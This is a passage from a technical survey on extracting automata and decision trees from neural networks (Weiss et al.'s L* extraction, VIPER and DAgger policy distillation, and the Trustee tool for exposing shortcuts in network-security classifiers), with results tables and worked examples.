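A recurrent network also reads a string one symbol at a time. After each symbol it updates a vector of numbers, $h_{t+1} = g(h_t, x_{t+1})$, and a classifier turns the final vector into "accept" or "reject". A membership query is easy to answer by running the network on the string. An equivalence query is much harder, because the network and the automaton could differ on any of infinitely many strings.

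Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, answer this question approximately by building a second, rougher automaton from the network's vectors. They divide the space of vectors into regions and treat each region as a state. To find the transitions out of a region, they take one vector the network has reached there and run the network from it on each symbol. This method goes back to Omlin and Giles (1996), who fixed the regions in advance, whereas Weiss and colleagues start with a single region and split it only when they have to.

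Their method explores the L* automaton and the rough one in parallel, trying shorter strings first. Two kinds of conflict can occur:

1. The network and the L* automaton classify a string differently. The string is a counterexample, and the method returns it to L*.
2. Two strings $w_1$ and $w_2$ lead to the same region but to different states of the L* automaton. Because L* never proposes an automaton with redundant states, some suffix $s$ makes its automaton accept one of $w_1s$ and $w_2s$ and reject the other, while the rough automaton has to classify both the same way. At least one of the two automata is therefore wrong about the network, so the method runs the network on both strings. If the L* automaton is wrong on either, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise the region is too coarse, and the method splits it and starts the exploration again.

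The method splits a region by fitting a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw a curved boundary between two groups of vectors. Each ordinary split adds one region, so the rough automaton grows slowly.

The divisible-by-three language shows how this search can succeed or fail. Suppose the network has learnt the language perfectly and L* has proposed the two-state automaton that accepts only strings without an a. The empty string and "a" start in the same region but lead to different states of the automaton. The automaton classifies both strings correctly, so the method splits the region. If "aa" now falls in the same region as "a", the exploration stops there without reaching "aaa", and the method accepts the wrong automaton. If further splits give "aa" its own region, the exploration continues to "aaa" and finds the counterexample.

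Because their coarse partition could lead the method to return small, wrong automata, Weiss and colleagues took two precautions. They supplied one string that the network accepts and one that it rejects as potential counterexamples. They also made the first split much finer than the rest, cutting the space along the ten dimensions in which the vectors differed most to create up to 1,024 regions.

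Every counterexample is genuine, because the network has classified it. Every state in the final automaton reflects a difference in how the network treats actual strings. A large automaton is therefore evidence that the network's behaviour is complicated, whereas a badly chosen partition could produce a large automaton even when the behaviour is simple.

### Results on trained networks

Weiss and colleagues used two common types of recurrent network, GRU and LSTM. For the main tests, they kept only networks that scored 100% on their training strings and at least 99.9% on separate random strings of up to 28 symbols. Seven networks had learnt the Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over 0 and 1. One of these languages contains the strings in which the difference between the numbers of 0s and 1s is divisible by three. The method recovered the correct automaton for all seven networks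 in under two seconds each.

They also generated random languages that need five or ten states, trained 54 networks on them, and allowed 30 seconds for each extraction. In 36 cases the method finished with an automaton for exactly the language the network was trained on. Eight of the nine GRU networks trained on ten-state languages over three symbols gave automata of 10 or 11 states, and the other gave one of 155. Six of the nine extractions ran out of time, but the last automata proposed still agreed closely with their networks. Average agreement was at least 99.8%, even on strings of 1,000 symbols. The method clearly failed on one LSTM network, accepting a two-state automaton when the network had been trained on a five-state language.

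Omlin and Giles's fixed partition did far worse on the same networks. Splitting every dimension in half gives at least $2^{50}$ regions, even for the smallest network. After 1,000 seconds the extractions were still incomplete and often had more than 60,000 states.

A simpler way to look for counterexamples is to try random strings. Weiss and colleagues compared the two searches on balanced parentheses, where every opening parenthesis needs a matching closing one and letters may appear anywhere. Each search had 400 seconds.

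| Network and search | Deepest nesting the automaton handled | Agreement with the network on its training strings |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, partition | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU, random strings | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM, partition | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM, random strings | 3 | 94.19% |

Each counterexample typically extended the automaton to handle one more level of nesting. For the GRU network, the partition search found ten counterexamples, each within 11 seconds. Random search found two, and the second took 32.6 seconds. The only balanced six-character string with three levels of nesting is ((())). With 28 possible characters, it turns up about once in 482 million uniform random draws of that length.

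### Mistakes in networks with perfect scores

The partition search also found an unbalanced string that the GRU network accepted, although the network had classified all of its roughly 44,700 training strings correctly. Weiss and colleagues found similar mistakes in networks trained on three other languages, though these networks had all scored 100% on their training and test strings. The table gives the last automaton L* proposed before each extraction timed out at 400 seconds.

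| Intended language | Training strings | States in the automaton | Agreement with the network on training strings | A mistake by the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 40,000 | 134 | Close to chance | Accepts "5x.nem" |
| The digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters anywhere | 20,000 | 118 | 100% | Accepts "aca11" |
| Lists in JSON, a text format for data | 20,000 | 441 | 100% | Accepts an opening bracket and a comma as a list item |

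On the email network, random search found no counterexample beyond the one supplied at the start.

A counterexample shows that the automaton and the network disagree, but deciding which is wrong requires knowing the intended language. For the digits network, L* had already proposed an automaton for the intended language when the search found "aca11", which the network misclassified. L* then had to change the automaton to reproduce the error. This made the automaton match the network more closely and the intended language less closely, which is appropriate when the goal is to explain the network rather than replace it, a distinction Zhou draws.

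The extracted automaton is hard to read, though. It has 118 states and, with 31 symbols, 3,658 transitions, while the intended digits language needs only seven states, including one for strings that can no longer be valid. The list of counterexamples is probably more useful to someone checking the network, since a short string that the network misclassifies is easy to understand and test.

### Finding no counterexample does not prove equivalence

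L* proposed the correct automaton for the digits language after 9.5 seconds, and the search took another 85.4 seconds to find "aca11". With a limit of one minute, the extraction would have returned a seven-state automaton, with no sign that the network had learnt anything else. Weiss and colleagues state that even when their two automata agree completely, the network may still differ from both.

Exhaustive testing is not a practical alternative. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out that the number of strings to check grows exponentially with their maximum length, and that a verifier that can only query the model has to try them all in the worst case. The parentheses task uses 28 characters, which gives about $3 \times 10^{14}$ strings of length ten alone.

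Two finite automata are much easier to compare. If they have $m$ and $n$ states and their languages differ, they differ on some string shorter than $m+n$ symbols, so checking every string below that length shows whether they are equivalent. This check can't be applied to a network because nobody knows what $m$ would be. Equivalence proofs exist for surrogates of some models with a known structure, such as ensembles of trees, but L* with an approximate search doesn't provide one.

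Random sampling gives a weaker guarantee. Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1987) compares equivalence queries with learning from random samples. If an automaton disagrees with the network on a share $\epsilon$ of strings, the chance that $N$ independent random strings reveal no disagreement is $(1-\epsilon)^N$. With $\epsilon = 0.1\%$ and $N = 3{,}000$, this is just under 5%. So if a single automaton is tested on 3,000 strings and no disagreement is found, we can be 95% confident that it differs from the network on less than 0.1% of strings drawn the same way. Such strings almost never contain deeply nested parentheses, so an automaton that is wrong on every deeply nested string could easily pass the test.

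There may also be no correct automaton to find. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the relevant condition, the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Put two strings in the same class if every possible continuation gives the same result after both. The language is regular exactly when the number of classes is finite, and the smallest automaton has one state per class. The divisible-by-three language has three classes. Balanced parentheses have infinitely many, because "(", "((" and "(((" each need a different number of closing parentheses. If a network had truly learnt this language, L* could go on adding levels of nesting forever without finishing. (A real computer stores numbers with limited precision, so a network does have finitely many states. But 100 numbers of 32 bits each can take $2^{3200}$ combinations of values, so this is little help.)

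### Transformers and language models

Most current language models are transformers, which don't carry a single state vector from one symbol to the next. They use attention, which combines information from all the positions available to it. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) therefore first build a model with a continuous state that imitates the transformer, and then extract an automaton from that model. Adriaensen and Maene object that the automaton's states then correspond to the intermediate model instead of the transformer. They apply the partition method directly to the vectors from which the transformer computes its output.

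Adriaensen and Maene trained three small transformers on each of seven regular languages, using strings of 32 symbols, and tested them on strings of 100. Each transformer had to predict the correct automaton's state. The method recovered the target automaton from 19 of the 21 transformers, usually in under a third of a second. They conclude that their method is faithful when the transformer has learnt the language.

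Two of the 19 successes, both on Parity (the strings with an odd number of 1s), are misleading. The transformers predicted Parity accurately only on strings shorter than those in training. In two of the three runs, the method approved the correct Parity automaton within a quarter of a second, but across all three runs, the extracted automata matched the transformers' predictions over the last ten positions of the long test strings only 49.6% of the time. The search had stopped before reaching strings long enough to reveal the difference.

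In a second experiment, Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on valid strings and got the opposite result, perfect fidelity with no accuracy. For the language of strings made entirely of 1s, the transformers got none of the last ten positions of the test strings right, and the extracted automata matched their predictions every time. The fault was visible in the automata, which had no state for strings that had already broken the rule. The transformers had never seen such a string in training.

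Language models give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and small differences in those probabilities would make a strict version of L* create new states endlessly. In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (2019), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav changed L* to compare conditional probabilities and ignore differences within a set tolerance. They applied this version to recurrent language models and extracted automata with probabilities on their transitions.

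Agarwal and colleagues propose a way to extract weighted automata, which assign a number to every string, from transformers. They rewrite the attention calculation in a one-layer transformer as a running total, as in a recurrent network, and then fit the automaton to a table of the model's outputs. The table has a row and a column for every string up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a maximum length of two, it would have about $6 \times 10^{18}$ entries. The running total also depends on the last token from the first step, so it must be recomputed from the start whenever a token is added to the text. Agarwal and colleagues have not yet implemented the method or tested it on real transformers.

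Other recent work avoids queries. L* has to try every symbol from every state, which is impossible when the symbols are vectors of real numbers, such as sensor readings. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) handles such inputs by learning from recorded runs of the network. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) learns from recorded runs of agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task step by step. It records which steps directly follow one another and builds a compact automaton in milliseconds, which can help to predict the agent's next step or warn that a run is likely to fail. But it learns only from positive examples and never queries the agent, so a missing transition may mean only that the recorded runs didn't include it.

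## VIPER: copying a control policy into a tree that can be verified

In 2017, Bastani and colleagues tried their tree-extraction algorithm on a controller as well as on classifiers. The controller balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. Its policy, the rule that gives an action for every state, takes four numbers as input: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The reward is 1 for each step that the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. They limited both their tree and a CART tree to 31 nodes.

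| Policy | Agreement with the original on test states | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 200.0 |
| Extracted tree | 86.8% | 190.0 |
| CART tree | 83.8% | 35.6 |

The trees' agreement scores differ by only three percentage points, yet the extracted tree keeps the pole up more than five times as long. If each tree kept disagreeing at the same rate while in control, the extracted tree would choose a different action from the original about 25 times in 190 steps, and the CART tree only about 6 times before its run ended. Whether a copy fails therefore depends on where it disagrees with the original, not only on how often.

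Even a seven-node extracted tree scored 152.3, and it was small enough to show that the policy treats left and right differently. It pushes right only if the pole's angle is at least −0.071 and its velocity is at least −0.286. An animation suggested that this is because the cart starts by moving left, which leaves the states in which it moves right relatively unexplored.

In their companion paper, Bastani and colleagues explain that they produced the original policy by dividing the states into a grid and using value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of the reward obtainable from each state. The policy was therefore not a neural network, but copying a policy is equally difficult however it was produced.

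### One wrong action leads to others

A policy's action helps determine the next state, whereas a classifier's mistake about one patient has no effect on which patient comes next. A copy that pushes the cart the wrong way may therefore tilt the pole further than the original policy ever let it tilt. The copy has no training examples from such states, so another wrong push becomes more likely.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. In plain imitation, the copy $\hat\pi$ learns from states that the original policy $\pi^*$ visits. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the copy chooses a different action in those states, and let $T$ be the number of steps in a run. If no step can cost more than 1, the total expected cost $J$ satisfies

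$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The square appears because there are $T$ opportunities for a first mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. With $T = 200$ and $\epsilon = 0.1\%$, the copy can lose up to 40 steps' worth of reward, even though it would make only 0.2 mistakes on average if it stayed on the original's path.

This growth can really happen. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. It errs with probability $\epsilon$ when it receives the correct previous item. When it has to use its own previous prediction instead, the expected number of mistakes over $T$ items is

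$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

For the same $T$ and $\epsilon$, this is about 17.7. The formula describes a program whose mistake carries over from item to item until a second mistake reverses it.

### DAgger: training on the states that the copy reaches

Further demonstrations by the original policy may not help, because they mostly cover the same states again. DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed, collects the states that the copy reaches:

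1. Run the original policy, record its action in each state it visits, and train a first copy on these examples.
2. Run the copy and record the states it visits.
3. Query the original policy for its action in each of those states.
4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones.
5. Train a new copy on the pooled data and return to step 2.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the copy that did best in validation.

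*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes DAgger as ordinary imitation with an interactive loop added, in which the original corrects the copy's actions. The pool also keeps states on which the two already agree, so correcting one mistake is less likely to undo what the copy had right. (Trustee later adapted this loop to classifiers.)

The corresponding guarantee is that at least one of the copies satisfies

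$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1),$$

provided that the number of rounds $N$ is large enough. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the average error of the best single copy available, measured over the states that the successive copies visited. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the original policy takes over immediately afterwards.

The strength of the guarantee depends largely on $u$. If the original can recover from any mistake within five steps, $u$ is at most about 5, and an error rate of 0.1% over 200 steps gives a bound of about 1 lost step, apart from the constant term. If one wrong push can make the pole certain to fall, $u$ may be close to 200, and the bound returns to about 40 steps. The guarantee is also weak if no available copy can imitate the original well, because $\epsilon_N$ then stays large however many rounds DAgger runs.

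Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In a kart-racing game, a person demonstrated the steering and a simple linear controller learned to copy it. Under plain imitation, extra laps of demonstration did not reduce how often the kart fell off the track, because the laps were very similar and rarely showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

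In Super Mario Bros., the original policy was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so a copy trained only on its games often got stuck against one. DAgger added those stuck positions to the training data, along with the moves the planner would use to escape them. The resulting controllers travelled about 3,000 units on average, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

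### Weighting a disagreement by what it could cost

DAgger counts every disagreement equally. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which gives more weight to states where a wrong action would be expensive. It takes its estimate of the expense from the original policy. Let $V(s)$ be the total reward that the original expects from state $s$ onwards, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the total if action $a$ comes first and the original then takes over. The weight of a state is

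$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

the reward lost through the worst possible action.

Suppose a controller has two actions and two types of state. The gap is 0.1 in type A and 10 in type B. A run of 1,000 decisions includes 980 in type A and 20 in type B, and the tree is so small that it can match the original on only one type.

| Tree | Agreement with the original | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Matches on A, wrong on B | 98% | 20 × 10 = 200 |
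| Matches on B, wrong on A | 2% | 980 × 0.1 = 98 |

The tree with 2% agreement loses less than half as much reward as the other tree, but an algorithm that minimises the number of disagreements will choose the other one. VIPER samples training examples from the pool with probability proportional to $w(s)$, so type B makes up 2% of the pool but about 67% of the training examples.

Bastani and colleagues prove that the total reward a copy gives up equals the sum of its losses, $V(s) - Q(s,a)$, over the states it visits and the actions it takes there. They also construct a case in which the copy that agrees more often with the original policy earns less reward. A corridor has a large prize through a side door near its left end and a slightly smaller prize at its right end, and the original policy walks left and takes the door. A copy that always walks left disagrees only at the door but earns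 nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly the full reward.

When there are more than two actions, the weight can overstate how much a wrong choice loses. If three actions lead to totals of 10, 9.9 and 0, the state has a weight of 10, but a tree that picks the second-best action loses only 0.1.

Otherwise, VIPER follows DAgger. In each round it runs the current tree, labels the states it reaches with the original policy's actions, adds them to the pool, draws a weighted sample and trains a new tree on it with CART. VIPER needs more access than TREPAN because it uses the network's value estimates as well as its chosen actions, and it needs a system or simulator in which to run the tree. If a network produces only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms as $Q$. The weight then depends on how much the probabilities differ between actions.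 This may be a poor measure of how much harm a wrong action would do if the network gives one action a high probability in states where the choice hardly matters.

The weighting also improves the theoretical guarantee by removing the factor $u$. Serious mistakes still weaken the guarantee, but only if the copy makes them. However, the theorem applies to learning algorithms with a convex loss function, which decision trees don't have, so Bastani and colleagues describe the tree version as a heuristic.

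### Smaller trees for the same reward

The evidence for the heuristic comes mainly from Pong, an Atari game in which the score runs from −21 to 21. The original policy was a network that played perfectly from screen images. The trees received a short list of numbers describing the position and motion of the ball and paddle. For each method, Bastani and colleagues looked for the smallest tree that reached a given score.

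| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER's trees are between 4 and 27 times smaller. Both methods need much larger trees to gain the last point, and the VIPER tree that plays perfectly is about six times the size of the one that plays nearly perfectly.

A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, which is too many to read comfortably. It also doesn't show how the network finds the ball in an image, because the tree receives the ball's position directly. Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees mainly because a computer can check them quickly.

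On cart-pole, VIPER earned the full reward of 200 with a tree of only three nodes (one test and two leaves). Fitted Q iteration, an older method that learns a tree policy without a network to imitate, reached only 104.3 after 200,000 practice runs.

### What the proofs cover

The most complete proof concerns a simplified version of Pong. The player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen, and the ball bounces off the other three sides. A network trained on this game kept the ball in play for all 250 steps in each of 50 test games. VIPER copied it into a 31-node tree that also played perfectly.

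To prove that the tree never loses, Bastani and colleagues used the fact that it gives a single action throughout each region defined by its tests. The ball moves in straight lines, so within each region the next state is a linear function of the current one. They then had to show that, assuming a minimum vertical speed, any ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then covers the next 40 steps, and so on. They used Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, to search for a starting state from which the ball would not return in time.

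Z3 found that the tree VIPER originally produced could lose, despite its perfect test record. If the ball begins close to the side of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and fail to reach it. Bastani and colleagues found two separate repairs. They could add a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the troublesome region, or lengthen the paddle from 8 units to 9. After either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that no counterexample remained. The proof therefore applies to a corrected tree or to an easier game.

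The network did not fail from that starting position, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it failed from others. A proof about the tree does not carry over to the network, because if the two choose different actions in even one state, the network can go on to states that the tree never reaches, and the proof does not cover what the network does there. The guarantee therefore holds only when the tree is in control.

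That makes the tree a replacement in Zhou's sense, so its reward matters more than its fidelity. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) mentions a compromise from earlier work, in which a simpler program acts as a shield and a controller switches between the program and the network. The guarantee then covers the two together.

The cart-pole proofs are much narrower. For a version of the task in which the cart also has to move right, Z3 proved that the tree keeps the pole from falling too far during the first ten steps of a 200-step run. This holds for starting states close to upright and for a linear approximation of the physics, which is good while the pole stays nearly vertical.

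Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the system returns to its upright resting position after a small disturbance. Neither the network nor the tree copied from it was stable, because a policy can earn the full reward even if the pole wobbles, as long as it doesn't fall. They therefore copied a different controller, computed from the equations of motion by a standard engineering method. The resulting three-node tree has a linear formula in each leaf. They proved it stable when all four measurements start within 0.03 of zero, again using an approximation of the physics. This is a useful result about trees, but because the tree wasn't copied from a neural network, it isn't an example of making a network's policy verifiable.

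Atari Pong had no usable model of how the game moves from one state to the next, so Bastani and colleagues could not prove that a tree would win. They instead checked robustness, which is how far the inputs can change before the tree's action changes. At each of five randomly chosen states, the check took under 3 seconds for VIPER's tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the larger DAgger tree. Reluplex, a program for verifying neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds at four of the states for a comparable network and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Robustness is a poor measure of how well a tree plays, however, because a tree that always moved the paddle up would be perfectly robust and still lose.

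### When the tree is too small for the policy it copies

A tree that will replace the network may not need to imitate it. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) argue in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* that imitation produces poor trees when the original policy is too complicated for a tree to represent. They illustrate this with a driving task in which a car travels 50 units along a three-lane road. The first lane has no potholes but gives 10% less reward per unit, while each pothole hit in the other two lanes subtracts 5. An expert with no size limit weaves between the other two lanes to avoid the potholes. A tree with only a few tests can't specify all those lane changes, and would do better to stay in the first lane and collect a reward of about 45.

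VIPER's shallow trees attempted the weaving anyway and hit potholes, partly because $Q(s,a)$ measures how good an action is if the expert takes over afterwards. On a clear stretch, entering a faster lane scores well because the expert would leave it before the next pothole, but it may be the wrong choice for a tree that can't.

Topin and colleagues avoid imitation by making the tree's tests part of the task. At each step, the learner can act or take a small penalty to test whether one measurement exceeds a chosen value. The policy's only input is the test results collected since its last action, so every policy the learner can produce is equivalent to a decision tree. A neural network can learn the policy, and an algorithm then converts it exactly into a tree.

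On the pothole task, these trees got more reward than VIPER's at every depth limit tested. In a second task, about making an item from prerequisites, both methods reached the best possible reward, but VIPER's trees had an average depth of 5.7 or 6.0, depending on the expert, compared with about 4 for the other trees. VIPER had copied complications that the task didn't require. Imitation did no harm on cart-pole, where two levels are enough and VIPER scored a perfect 200.

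Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, go further and search for the best possible tree of a fixed size. Their method gives a solver the problem

$$\max \sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\, r_{s,a} \quad\text{with}\quad x_{s,a} \le \frac{\pi_{s,a}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $r_{s,a}$ is the expected immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $x_{s,a}$ measures how often the policy takes that action there. The variable $\pi_{s,a}$ is 1 if the tree selects $a$ in $s$ and 0 otherwise, so the constraint rules out any action that the tree doesn't select. The discount factor $\gamma$, which they set to 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Other constraints describe the tree and the way actions lead from state to state. No expert appears anywhere in the problem.

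They compared this method with VIPER on 13 small tasks, allowing each tree at most seven tests and each method two hours. VIPER imitated a policy that was already optimal, so a weak teacher can't explain its results. On the scale below, 0 is the reward of a random policy and 1 is the best reward possible without a size limit.

| Task | VIPER | Direct optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
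| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Exclusive-or | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Blackjack | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noughts and crosses | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Vos and Verwer report that direct optimisation wins on 11 of the 13 tasks, but this count includes three ties. VIPER scored higher on the other two.

The frozen lake shows most clearly how imitation wastes a small tree's leaves. The player has to cross slippery ice without falling into holes. On the largest lake, the expert often goes through the right-hand side, so VIPER's tree uses some of its few leaves for actions there. But the tree never gets that far when it follows its own policy, and it has too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left. VIPER's pooled data always include the expert's path from the first round and the paths of every earlier tree, so running the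 current tree doesn't remove the problem.

In the exclusive-or task, the gap in the table probably comes from CART's greedy choice of splits rather than from imitation. A tree within the size limit can represent the best policy perfectly, and a better tree-learning algorithm might find it while still imitating the expert.

Direct optimisation needs a complete description of every state, action and transition probability, while VIPER needs only a simulator. The solver proved its tree optimal on only seven of the 13 tasks. On the largest task, noughts and crosses, which has 2,424 states, it did worse than VIPER in the time allowed. I would try direct optimisation before VIPER on a small, fully specified problem, but it could not have produced the Atari Pong tree because nobody had the required model of the game.

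Another response is to use a model that can represent more than a single tree can. Vasic and colleagues combine several small trees with a linear rule that chooses which one to use, so the boundary between them can run diagonally. For a policy that splits a 10 × 10 grid along its diagonal, VIPER needed 21 nodes and their model needed 3. On a lunar-landing task, their best model scored over 260, VIPER's best tree about 215, and the network they both copied only 190.9. Their model's lead over the network may be partly luck, since they picked the best of many trained copies. On cart-pole, both methods reached the maximum score of 200, but their model matched the network on over 99% of actions, compared with 97% for VIPER's tree.

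Using a larger tree can also work. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, VIPER copied a network into a tree with 9,757 nodes that kept 96% of the network's reward. That tree is nearly 13 times the size of the one that played Pong perfectly. Its 4,879 leaves are too many to read in practice, and Bastani and colleagues reported no proof about it.

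## Trustee: finding shortcuts in network-security classifiers

A security team considering a traffic classifier needs to know whether it will work on the team's own network. High test scores don't show this, because the test traffic usually comes from the same recordings as the training traffic. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, a tool that copies the classifier into a decision tree. An expert reads the tree for signs that the classifier has learnt details of how the recordings were made rather than what an attack looks like.

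### Why operators want to inspect a classifier

An operator who installs a traffic classifier gives it control over decisions such as which connections count as attacks. Jacobs and colleagues define trust as being comfortable with giving up that control. *Bootstrapping Trust in ML4Nets Solutions with Hybrid Explainability* (Elfandi, Sagalyn and colleagues) argues that machine learning will succeed in this field only if operators are willing to deploy it. According to *Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), many operators hesitate to deploy deep-learning intrusion detectors because the detectors give no clear reasons for their decisions.

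They also have reason to doubt the data. Companies rarely share real traffic because it can expose their users' private information and their own commercial details. Many public datasets therefore come from small test networks where researchers staged the attacks, and a classifier can learn to predict the label from anything peculiar to the staging.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label only because of how the dataset was made. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Shape and position both predicted the label in the training pictures, and the network learnt position. It did no better than guessing when the researchers controlled for position, but a test set in which position still predicted the label would not have revealed the problem.

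### How Trustee builds its tree

Trustee needs a dataset, normally the classifier's training data, and access to the classifier's predictions. The numbers below are the starting settings that Jacobs and colleagues suggest.

1. Label every input in the dataset with the classifier's prediction. These labelled inputs form the pool.
2. Draw a random sample of 30% from the pool and split it into a training part and a test part.
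3. Train a tree on the training part with CART.
4. Find the disagreements in the test part and add them to the pool, labelled with the classifier's answers.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 50 trees, and keep the one with the highest fidelity.
6. Prune that tree to the 10 branches that decide the most inputs.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until there are 10 pruned trees, and return the one that agrees most with the others.

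Step 4 adapts DAgger but, unlike DAgger, doesn't collect new inputs. The disagreements already come from the pool, so adding them back only duplicates them, making them more likely to appear in the next sample. Suppose a pool of 10,000 inputs contains 50 of a rare kind that every tree gets wrong, and each round draws 3,000 inputs and holds out 900 of them for testing. About 9% of the rare inputs land in the test part each round and gain a copy, so their number doubles in about eight rounds. Errors on them then count for more when later trees are trained.

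Jacobs and colleagues tested this step by leaving it out. The step made no useful difference for classifiers that a small tree could already match. For a classifier whose tree had up to 1,491 nodes, the step made the tree roughly 20% smaller and raised fidelity by 2 to 3%.

The repetition in step 7 guards against an unlucky sample. Suppose trees A and B give the same answer on 95% of inputs, A and C on 90%, and B and C on 85%. A has the highest mean agreement, 92.5%, so Trustee returns A. In 50 runs without this step on one dataset, most trees agreed closely with the others, but a few had a mean agreement of only about 80%. The measure compares only the trees' answers, so two trees can agree perfectly while using different features.

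Trustee prunes the tree to make it readable. Each branch is a rule that leads from the root to an answer, and Trustee ranks the branches by how many inputs follow them, then keeps the highest-ranked ones. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the rarely used branches mostly reflect quirks of the training data. Their method produced trees about as faithful as those of the same size from cost-complexity pruning, a standard alternative, but it lets users choose directly how many branches to read.

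For classifiers, Trustee measures fidelity as the F1 score of the tree's predictions against the classifier's answers. Its public library prints this score separately from the tree's accuracy on the true labels.

### A VPN detector that read the recording format

A virtual private network (VPN) sends traffic through an encrypted tunnel. In 2017, Wang and colleagues published a convolutional neural network that distinguishes VPN traffic from other traffic using 784 bytes from each session. Its precision and recall were at least 99.9% for both classes.

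Trustee copied this network into a tree with three tests and four leaves, small enough to need no pruning. The tree used only bytes 43, 47 and 49 (counting from zero) and gave the same answer as the network on every test case, a fidelity of 1.00.

Jacobs and colleagues examined the recordings to find out what these bytes meant. Each recording begins with 40 bytes of information about the recording itself. An Ethernet header always comes next in the non-VPN recordings, but about 90% of the VPN recordings have no such header. In those VPN recordings, byte 49 identifies the transport protocol and is either 6 or 17. In the other recordings, it is part of the sending machine's hardware address and can have almost any value. The tree first tests whether byte 49 is at most 17, which mostly separates recordings with an Ethernet header from those without one. Two non-VPN machines happened to have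 a low value there, and the test on byte 43 picks out their traffic.

To test whether the network used these three bytes too, Jacobs and colleagues changed them in the VPN samples to the values found in random non-VPN samples. A classifier that followed the tree's rules would then have misclassified every VPN sample. Next, they altered longer stretches of bytes.

| Bytes altered | Network's average recall | Network's average F1 |
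|---|---|---|
| None | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.757 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.555 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes had no effect. The tree had matched all the network's answers but was wrong about which bytes the network needed, because other bytes near the start identified the class just as well. The broader suspicion had more support, because altering the first 128 bytes left the network little better than random guessing, even though the other 656 bytes were intact.

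That last test has two weaknesses. An Ethernet header, an internet header and a short transport header end around byte 82, so the test also altered some of the traffic's contents. Random bytes also produce sessions unlike any in the training data, which could cause errors for that reason alone. Giving both classes the same kind of header would be a cleaner test.

### A Heartbleed detector that knew one version of the attack

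Heartbleed is an attack on servers that use encrypted connections. The attacker sends a short "heartbeat" message but overstates its length, and a vulnerable server fills the rest of its reply with data from its memory. CIC-IDS-2017, a widely used synthetic dataset, contains Heartbleed and 12 other attacks, with 78 ready-made features for each flow (the packets of one connection). Several published classifiers have average precision and recall above 99% on it.

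Jacobs and colleagues reproduced these results with a random forest. They noticed that the quarter of the data held out for testing contained as few as three Heartbleed flows, compared with up to 680,000 from another attack. Catching all three would be weak evidence that a detector works, since one that catches only 37% of Heartbleed flows would do so about one time in 20. They balanced the training data by repeating examples from the rare classes, retrained the forest and ran Trustee.

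The tree had a fidelity of 0.99 but 899 nodes, too many to read. Pruning it to three branches showed that a single test, whether the largest packet from the server exceeded about 12,000 bytes, identified all the Heartbleed flows. When Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets separated the Heartbleed flows almost as well. The recordings showed that both values were unusually high because whoever staged the attack had never closed the connection between heartbeat messages.

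Large replies are a real sign of Heartbleed, but an attacker doesn't need to keep the connection open. Jacobs and colleagues therefore used the same tool and packet sizes to generate 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection once the server had leaked data, and the forest missed all of them.

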